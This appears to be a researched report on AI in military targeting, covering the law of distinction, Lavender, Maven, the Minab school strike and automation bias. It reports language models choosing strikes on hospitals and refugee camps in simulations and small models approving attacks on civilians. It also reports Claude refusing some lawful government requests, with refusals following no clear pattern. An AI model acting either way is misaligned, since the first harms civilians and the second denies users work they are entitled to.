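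In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). This does not show that software can recognise a surrender by itself, because people can watch through a robot's cameras and control it remotely.

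Real gestures of surrender may be incomplete. A man with a broken arm may raise only one hand, and a man trapped under rubble may shout to a drone that has no microphone. Some weapons can't detect a surrender at all. For example, an anti-tank weapon that finds tanks by radar will not register a crewman waving a white cloth from the hatch.

Wood replies that the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known. A pilot strafing a trench can't see which soldiers are already wounded, but that doesn't make strafing illegal. This is a fair answer for weapons with unavoidable limits, but armies choose what their weapons can sense. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that speeds up its own attacks can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. By the same reasoning, an army that could have fitted a camera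 has a weak excuse for missing the white cloth.

Once the man has made clear that he intends to surrender, the law protects him. It does not generally require an attacker to give him the chance to do so, so whether to hold fire for another minute in case he surrenders is again a moral choice.

### The girl with goats

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recalls lying with a sniper team on a ridge in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six came towards them with goats. She walked a slow loop around the team, watching them, and they heard the chirp of a radio. They concluded that she was scouting for Taliban fighters, who arrived soon afterwards.

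A camera would have shown a child and some goats, and perhaps the radio. The soldiers inferred the rest from her path, her glances and the sound. If they were right, her act probably met all three of the ICRC's criteria. Reporting a team's position so that others can attack it is harmful and an integral part of the attack, and the belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act, not on whether a small child understands it. Under the guidance, even children can lose their protection this way.

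She was therefore probably a lawful target, but Scharre writes that nobody on the team suggested shooting her. He thinks a machine programmed to follow the law of war perfectly would have shot her. That view is slightly unfair to the law, because the ICRC's guidance also advises using no more force than necessary, and the soldiers could leave. However, some governments reject parts of the guidance, including this one.

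A programmer could add a rule against firing at children. It would have saved this girl, if the system could judge her age, but it would also protect a 15-year-old firing a machine gun into a clinic. The programmer could write an exception for him, and then more exceptions for any other cases that came to mind. The Rangers used their judgement, and didn't need a rule about young goatherds to see that they shouldn't shoot her even though the law allowed it.

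### Why labelled pictures are not enough

Project Maven's models got better at finding tanks in snow after training on pictures of tanks in snow. More pictures don't help in the same way when fighters and civilians look alike. Suppose 100 men wear the same clothes and carry the same rifles across similar fields, and 30 of them are fighters. From the pictures alone, a classifier can do no better than give each man a 30% chance of being a fighter. If it has to choose one label for each man, it will label all 100 men civilians and be wrong about the 30 fighters. A million more pictures would only make the 30% estimate more precise. To do better, the classifier needs other information, such as where each man came from or whom he has called.

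Two simulations from 2026 tested a simpler version of this problem, with drones instead of people. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, three small general-purpose models defended an area against hostile drones. The models saw a picture of each approaching object, some of which were birds or civilian drones. Over 240 games they attacked at most one bird, but each model attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more, because these looked much like the hostile ones.

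A stronger model did much better in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026). As commander, it sent a defender after a bird or a civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw one. Teams of cheaper models each lost 3 to 5 of their 20 defenders to harmless objects. The pictures evidently contained faint clues that the stronger model could use. Even a better model couldn't find such clues in pictures of 100 men who look identical.

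**Status can also change within minutes.** Suppose a man digging in his field goes to the roadside, digs a hole, puts a mine in it, and is back in his field within an hour. Unless he belongs to an armed group, the law protects him before and after he lays the mine, but not while he is doing it. Still pictures from all three stages would show a man with a spade. A useful label would therefore have to cover a stretch of video, and the system would have to keep a record of earlier observations, which Uber's software failed to do with Elaine Herzberg.

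Fighters may dress as civilians to avoid being attacked. The law requires them to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, and it prohibits perfidy, which means feigning protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a hypothetical convoy of driverless carriers that a defender's software classifies as protected. The software withholds fire, and minutes later the carriers release armed drones. The article discusses whether this is perfidy, since the convoy deceived no human.

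Whatever the legal answer, the convoy exploits a fixed rule, much as the adversarial Go program exploited KataGo. If a weapon always spares vehicles with a red cross, an enemy can paint one on a truck to protect it. If developers then train the weapon to give the red cross less weight, it becomes more likely to attack real ambulances.

Reliable labels are scarce even for equipment. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used a collection from public sources with about 50 pictures for each of 18 types of military vehicle, most of them sharp and well centred. Its collection of dog pictures had about 86 for each of 93 breeds. An expert can check the label on a picture of a tank by looking at it, but somebody would have to investigate the man with the spade to check whether he was a fighter, and that may be impossible during a war. If an army records every man it kills as a fighter, a model trained on those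 records will learn the army's assumption.

Collecting the training images would also be a large job. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes training a system to recognise protected people, using images with an even spread of combatants and non-combatants in different contexts and as many night scenes as day scenes.

### Models that are told who is who

A system might identify everyone correctly and still choose an unlawful target. Researchers have tested the choice of target separately by giving language models written descriptions, so the models don't have to recognise anything in a picture.

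Models usually refuse openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment with eight models and 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%.

Language models did worse when they had to choose targets themselves. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises for *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on five plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third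 and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

These shares are high partly because each simulation gave the models many chances to strike civilians. With six countries each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns, a simulation can include up to 252 actions. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4% of that maximum, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9, about 0.4%. But a war also involves many decisions, so a low error rate per decision is not reassuring. The models are now old, and playing a government is different from advising a commander who has legal staff.

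*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected buildings and facilities with both civilian and military uses. Each model recommended a course of action, and three language models assessed the answers using checklists written by experts in military law.

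| Model | Legal constraints identified | Legally compliant | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
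| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that many violations occurred because the model did not recognize that a rule applied. The large commercial models made most of their errors in subtle cases, for example by misjudging proportionality. The three small models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places.

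The small models matter because an enemy can jam a weapon's radio link, leaving it to rely on whatever model fits on board. Li and colleagues ran these models on a gaming laptop, where each decision took about half a minute. Compressing the models made them somewhat faster but much less lawful. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

The exact scores deserve some caution. The three models that applied the checklists were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, so they helped to mark their own answers. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March. Newer models may score higher. Most importantly, no officers or military lawyers took the same test, so there is no human score to compare with the 92%.

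### The case against delegation

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons that target people. It would allow others, such as missile defences, under human supervision and with limits on their targets, area and duration of use. Its objection to targeting people is partly ethical, so the objection would remain even if the weapons became very accurate.

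The computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that machines' sensors couldn't reliably separate civilians from combatants, and that machines lacked the common sense to interpret a situation. He also argued that they had no usable definition of a civilian, because a programmer can't turn "anyone who is not a combatant" into a test on sensor data. Advances since then have weakened his point about sensors, and general-purpose models have shown some ability to interpret situations, but the problem of definition has changed less.

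With deep learning, developers don't have to write the definition down, because the network learns from examples. They still have to decide which examples to label as lawful targets, and the network may learn a shortcut, such as treating a beard and a pickup truck as signs of a lawful target. Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar, has examined the problems deep learning raises for the law of war.

Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing covers decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve. The organization warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, that attacks are becoming too fast for proper precautions, and that people tend to defer to a machine's output. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and campaigns separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

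Human Rights Watch's point about testing is the most closely connected with brittleness. An attacker who has to limit harm to civilians must be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. Human Rights Watch argues that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system used in another. Maven's drop in accuracy from desert to jungle supports this. But the moratorium is very broad, since it could also stop uses of AI that help people notice civilians they would otherwise miss.

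### Frightened soldiers and idealised humans

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has replied to critics that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers do. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot at someone who makes an ambiguous movement, whereas a robot has no life to protect and can wait until that person fires. It also doesn't seek revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting someone or needlessly damaging property.

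Arkin's argument about fear is a stronger case for sending machines into danger than for letting them choose targets. Fear probably causes many unlawful shootings, but a remotely controlled drone also removes the operator from danger, and it leaves the decision with a person. Autonomy offers a further advantage mainly where the radio link fails or events move too fast for an operator.

Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. Decades of psychological research show that bias, stress and exhaustion distort decisions, especially in combat. Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

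Heller is right that the comparison should be with real soldiers. But proof that people make many mistakes doesn't show that machines make fewer, and both need to be tested on the same scenes, including unfamiliar ones. Heller finds a different objection most persuasive, that democratic governments may go to war more readily if machines reduce the deaths on both sides.

### Who has to distinguish

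Wood argues that the principle of distinction applies to the people who carry out attacks, so the debate over whether autonomous weapons can tell combatants from civilians is misdirected. A bomb can't tell a soldier from a child, but it is lawful if the person who drops it chooses the target and the moment properly. An autonomous weapon likewise only carries out a process that somebody started, so the law binds the commander who decides where and how to use it. For example, using an autonomous anti-tank weapon may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful near a building site full of heavy vehicles.

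Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. He supposes that destroying it is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and would kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if these are the only two options, the commander must use the drone, because the law requires the less harmful means.

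The bomb kills the civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone aims at them, but Wood argues that this makes no legal difference because the drone is not an agent and can't attack anybody in the legal sense. In both cases, Wood says, the commander attacks the command centre, expecting some civilians to die. This is a coherent reading of the law, though the ICRC's wish to ban weapons that target people suggests that many will still see a moral difference.

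The example is persuasive partly because even a drone that mistook every civilian in the building for a fighter would kill no more of them than the bomb. There is no such limit where bombing would be unlawful. Suppose a commander considers sending the drone after two fighters in a market with 500 civilians, and tests show that it mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. He should expect about five civilian deaths. If unfamiliar clothing and tools raise the error rate to 10%, the drone would kill about 50 civilians, and he would learn of the higher error rate only after the attack.

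Wood accepts that a weapon must be predictable enough for its mission, so he and Human Rights Watch disagree less about the law than about whether a commander can know the weapon's error rate in advance. A commander often can with a missile defence at sea, where few civilian objects resemble a missile. But the record of Maven and the Air Force's missile detector suggests that commanders usually can't know the error rate of a weapon that targets people in a town where nobody has tested it.

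### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also central to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two were negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reported. Anthropic said it kept the weapons ban because today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely. Better models could remove this objection, but not the ICRC's.

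The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage, and Anthropic sued. The government argued in court that the restrictions might disable systems during operations and left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

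Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". Her order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in the separate Washington case (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

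The rulings differ because the cases involved different laws, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece. The law in the California case mainly concerns hostile or malicious conduct. The law in the Washington case covers anyone able to disrupt the technology, so the appeals court could count openly stated restrictions as a risk. At the end of September, the California order still appeared to be in force.

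The Pentagon's concern has some basis. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments and intercepted material. Li and colleagues also found that refusals followed no clear legal pattern. The commercial models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. A commander can't rely on a model that may refuse a lawful task without warning. This unpredictability is also a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill, since it may be just as hard to predict when it will pick the wrong person.

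## Who made the error in AI-assisted strikes

In most known strikes involving AI, a decision-support system proposes targets and a person approves them. These systems are not the autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. If such a strike kills the wrong people, the fault may lie with the model that labelled them, the data it worked from, the staff who checked its output, or the policy on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Each of these needs a different fix, so they are worth separating even where there is little public evidence.

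### From data to a proposed target

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an invented man called Christo. Software scanning satellite images flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go, and an army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. Christo's phone enters the site and sends a text. A program translates the text, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure, but the analyst on duty can't read the dialect to check the translation. Other software has scored Christo 7 out of 10 for likely membership of the enemy army, based on his contacts, posts and movements, and it classifies anyone scoring 7 or more as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score, and commanders then quickly sign off.

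People check the target twice in this story, but the second check depends on the first. The commanders read a report that calls Christo an active member, and they may not know that nobody verified the translation.

A score can also count one fact several times. Suppose the odds that a man in the town is a fighter are 1 to 50, and that three clues (calls to soldiers, soldiers among his online friends, trips near a base) are each five times as common among fighters as among other men. If the clues are independent, the odds become

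1/50 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2.5

which is a chance of about 71%. But if the man has a brother in the army who lives near the base, the brother may explain all three clues. Together they are then worth little more than one, and the chance is only about 9%. An analyst could find this out, though probably not in three minutes.

### Lavender and the 10% error rate

Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described Lavender, the best-known system of this kind, in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. At its peak, the system had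 marked 37,000 people.

The officers said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct, and that the army then allowed wide use of the list. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied this. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets, that the army did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Some of the disagreement could come from differences between the rules and what people did under pressure, but the two sides contradict each other on whether software identified militants. No outsider has examined the system, the hand-checked sample or the approval records, so the 10% figure and the number of strikes that began with a Lavender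 score are unverified.

If the 10 percent error rate is right, a list of 10,000 people contains about 1,000 who are not militants. A hand check of 300 names would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 660 to 1,340. At 20 seconds a name, one person could check the whole list in about 56 hours. But checking only that each target is a man would catch only the women on the list, so if 50 of the 1,000 misidentified people are women, 950 errors would remain.

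The officers seem to have meant that 10% of the people on the list were wrongly included. If the system had instead wrongly listed 10% of all civilians, then in a population of a million adults with 30,000 militants, it would have put 97,000 civilians on the list, more than three times the number of militants.

An accuracy figure that is correct for one sample may not stay correct. Lowering the score needed for inclusion adds people about whom the evidence is weaker. Under bombing, ordinary families also move house, lose phones and borrow them, and a model could classify this as militant behaviour. The training labels may have been wrong too. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted such people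 as correctly identified.

The policy on acceptable civilian harm can affect the death toll more than the model's errors do. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, while the army says it assesses proportionality for each strike. Suppose an army attacks 10,000 listed people at home, 1,000 of whom were listed by mistake, and each strike kills three bystanders on average. Removing half of the wrong names would spare 500 targets and 1,500 bystanders. Reducing the average to two bystanders would spare 10,000 people without any change to the model.

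### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack.

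The vehicle was carrying Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, and two friends who were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The military rejected his claim for harm. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Nothing in the public account suggests that the model made a mistake, since there was a vehicle where it detected one. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, recommends measuring detection accuracy in new terrain, but a more accurate detector would have found the same vehicle. Somebody still had to work out who was in it and why it was there. The commander may have misjudged this, or the rules for the raid may have let him attack without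 knowing. The answer depends on what he saw and what his orders were, which may be in the unreleased review.

The human observers had accidentally protected the three men by missing the vehicle. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more chances to attack the wrong one, so detections need more careful checking as detectors improve.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

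Single strikes can't show whether AI makes a campaign more or less dangerous for civilians, so Shabibi compared two periods in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. In the table below, the last row is derived from the two before it.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
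| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The data come from Airwars, which compiles and grades reports of civilian deaths from military statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and released documents (The Intercept, 2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 244 to 407 alleged civilian deaths since 2007. Of these, 91 to 167 rest on reports that Airwars rates as fair or that American forces have confirmed, and the forces themselves confirm five. Because Airwars used the same method for both periods, the comparison between them is more reliable than either total, provided that local reporting did not improve in between.

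Most of the rise in deaths comes from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from the increase in deaths per strike, but that increase is weak evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

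Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since part of its purpose is to find more targets faster. But the rules also changed in 2017, when the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes both changes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

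The pace had already increased before Maven arrived. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an older Airwars count of 67 American actions in ten years under Bush and Obama, or about seven a year. There were 64 strikes in the two years before Maven, or 32 a year. The older count also includes at least 59 alleged deaths from those 67 actions (0.88 each) and at least 134 from 276 actions in Trump's first term (0.49 each), so alleged deaths per action fell over this longer period. The count covers ground raids and Trump's first year, most of which came before Maven, so it doesn't rule out harm from the software, but the direction of the trend evidently depends on the baseline.

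It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in Somalia, where the first operators to receive it switched it off. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. With that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They could also compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months just after Maven arrived.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. Palantir, the software company that took over much of the work on Maven after Google withdrew, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

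### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified the site as military.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people planning strikes.

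The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that that database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. They reportedly worked from a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, so either the image was older than reported or nobody recognised what was in it.

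The main error was therefore in the data, because a concept shift had made the old classification wrong. Repeated reviews give little protection against this if every reviewer starts from the same record. If three reviewers each miss 20% of such errors independently, only 0.8% would get past all three, but close to 20% may still do so if they all use the same outdated record.

Policy choices made a correction less likely. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said the demand for such an assault left less time to finalise targets (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The civilian-protection units never reviewed the site. Military Times reported that the Pentagon had cut staff at its main civilian-protection centre by about 90% in February, and had cut the regional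 command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Military doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is not publicly known whether anyone used it.

The model's role is the least clear. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has Anthropic's Claude built in. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and proposes targets. The officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, but nobody has published details of that reliance. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show an AI system choosing the school by itself. The software may have proposed the site, or only processed a target already on an old list.

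Published death tolls also differ. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's breakdown, and legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) gives a higher total.

| Origin of the count | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's investigation (Los Angeles Times) | More than 150 | At least 123 |
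| Prosecutor in Minab, April (DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN and Iranian officials (Military Times, March) | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Crootof, April | At least 175 | "Mainly schoolgirls" |

The prosecutor called 156 the final toll. It includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child. The count of boys and girls conflicts with the description of the dead as mainly schoolgirls.

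The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force the report's release. UN investigators had by then found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the causes still comes from anonymous officials.

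### Would AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026) that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Human analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school, including its website and its entries in Iranian business listings. Software can compare images pixel by pixel, and a language model can search the web for every address on a list.

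This is plausible, and such a check would take little work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and an automated comparison with maps and recent images finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Analysts would then have about 59 sites to examine, which six people could do in about ten hours if each site took an hour.

However, the military did have AI on the day of the strike, and it did not prevent the error. Albergotti's own account suggests a reason. Reviewers would normally send a target for computerised image comparison when they notice an anomaly, so the software looks for a change only after a person suspects one. The claim compares a hypothetical check with the people who were actually there. It was also written before the September reports of overreliance on AI. The Pentagon could test the claim by running such a check on old target lists that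 contain known errors and counting the errors found and the false alarms.

### The Kabul strike

People can make the same kind of error without a targeting model. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and the drone's operators had been warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. He loaded containers of water, which the operators mistook for explosives.

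The published explanations describe human mistakes and attribute none of them to Maven. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. He also said that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. The operators saw the car and the containers correctly but misinterpreted them.

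Kabul was not an isolated case. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Because that figure is a share of harmful incidents, it doesn't give an error rate per strike to compare with a machine's, but it is evidence against assuming that human decisions are safe.

### Automation bias in experiments

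A person who checks a machine's output can also err through automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine even when one's job is to correct it. Crootof gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its combat system, in Crootof's account, mislabelled the plane as a fighter. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread correct data, so the example is disputable and experiments give clearer evidence of automation bias.

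In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and all had gauges that were always right. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases.

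Experts also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

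These results mean that a reviewer catches fewer of a machine's mistakes than her own skill would suggest. They don't mean that software makes people worse overall, and the Swedish screening trial found the opposite. If a list had 1,000 wrong names, reviewers who behaved like the experienced radiologists would miss 550 of them, and reviewers who behaved like the inexperienced ones would miss 800. These figures are only an illustration, because none of the experiments involved trained officers approving strikes.

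In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and the effect levelled off with more knowledge. A short training course could therefore increase reviewers' trust in AI.

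### Human approval as a remedy

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, said this is meant to avoid hitting civilians. He does want machines to take over more of the operators' other work.

This arrangement has an advantage if the operator is watching live video, because he can see a child or a white flag that appeared after the target was chosen. By contrast, the officers who approved the Minab strike apparently had the same outdated record as everyone else. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks the missile almost certainly flew to coordinates it had been given. But live video is not enough, since the operators in Kabul watched their target for hours. The Ukrainian companies also gave no figures for how often operators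 refuse a target, and jamming can cut the video link when it is needed.

A second purpose of requiring a person's approval is to make somebody answerable for the strike. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at the military command for the Middle East, said that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, not a machine or a software engineer. That is a good reason to require approval, but being answerable doesn't make a person any better at finding errors.

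An army can measure whether its reviewers catch wrong targets. If a hand check shows that one in ten proposed targets is wrong, and reviewers approve 99 out of 100, they must be missing at least nine-tenths of the errors. Airports use a more direct test: software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of bags to see whether screeners notice. Commanders could do the same with false targets, as long as someone reliably removed them before a strike.

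Reviewers also need time. Twenty people working 12 hours each have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Giving every target an hour would take 84 people. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the error at Minab, because the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years, according to Albergotti. Staff could have checked it long before anyone ordered 1,000 strikes in a day.

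## Machine verdicts on moral questions

Moral questions rarely have a known correct answer, unlike tests that plant false targets in a strike list. Researchers have therefore tested machines' moral verdicts mainly by comparing them with people's verdicts on the same case, or by checking whether rewording the same case changes the verdict.

### How Delphi learned from people's opinions

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a narrow system that makes moral judgements. Visitors typed in an act and got back a short verdict, such as "it's good" for helping a friend and "it's bad" for helping a friend spread fake news.

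*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which were turned into questions and answers. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and in this case were mostly educated, white and American. Before this training, the model had already learned from general text and common-sense questions. It needed this background because judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

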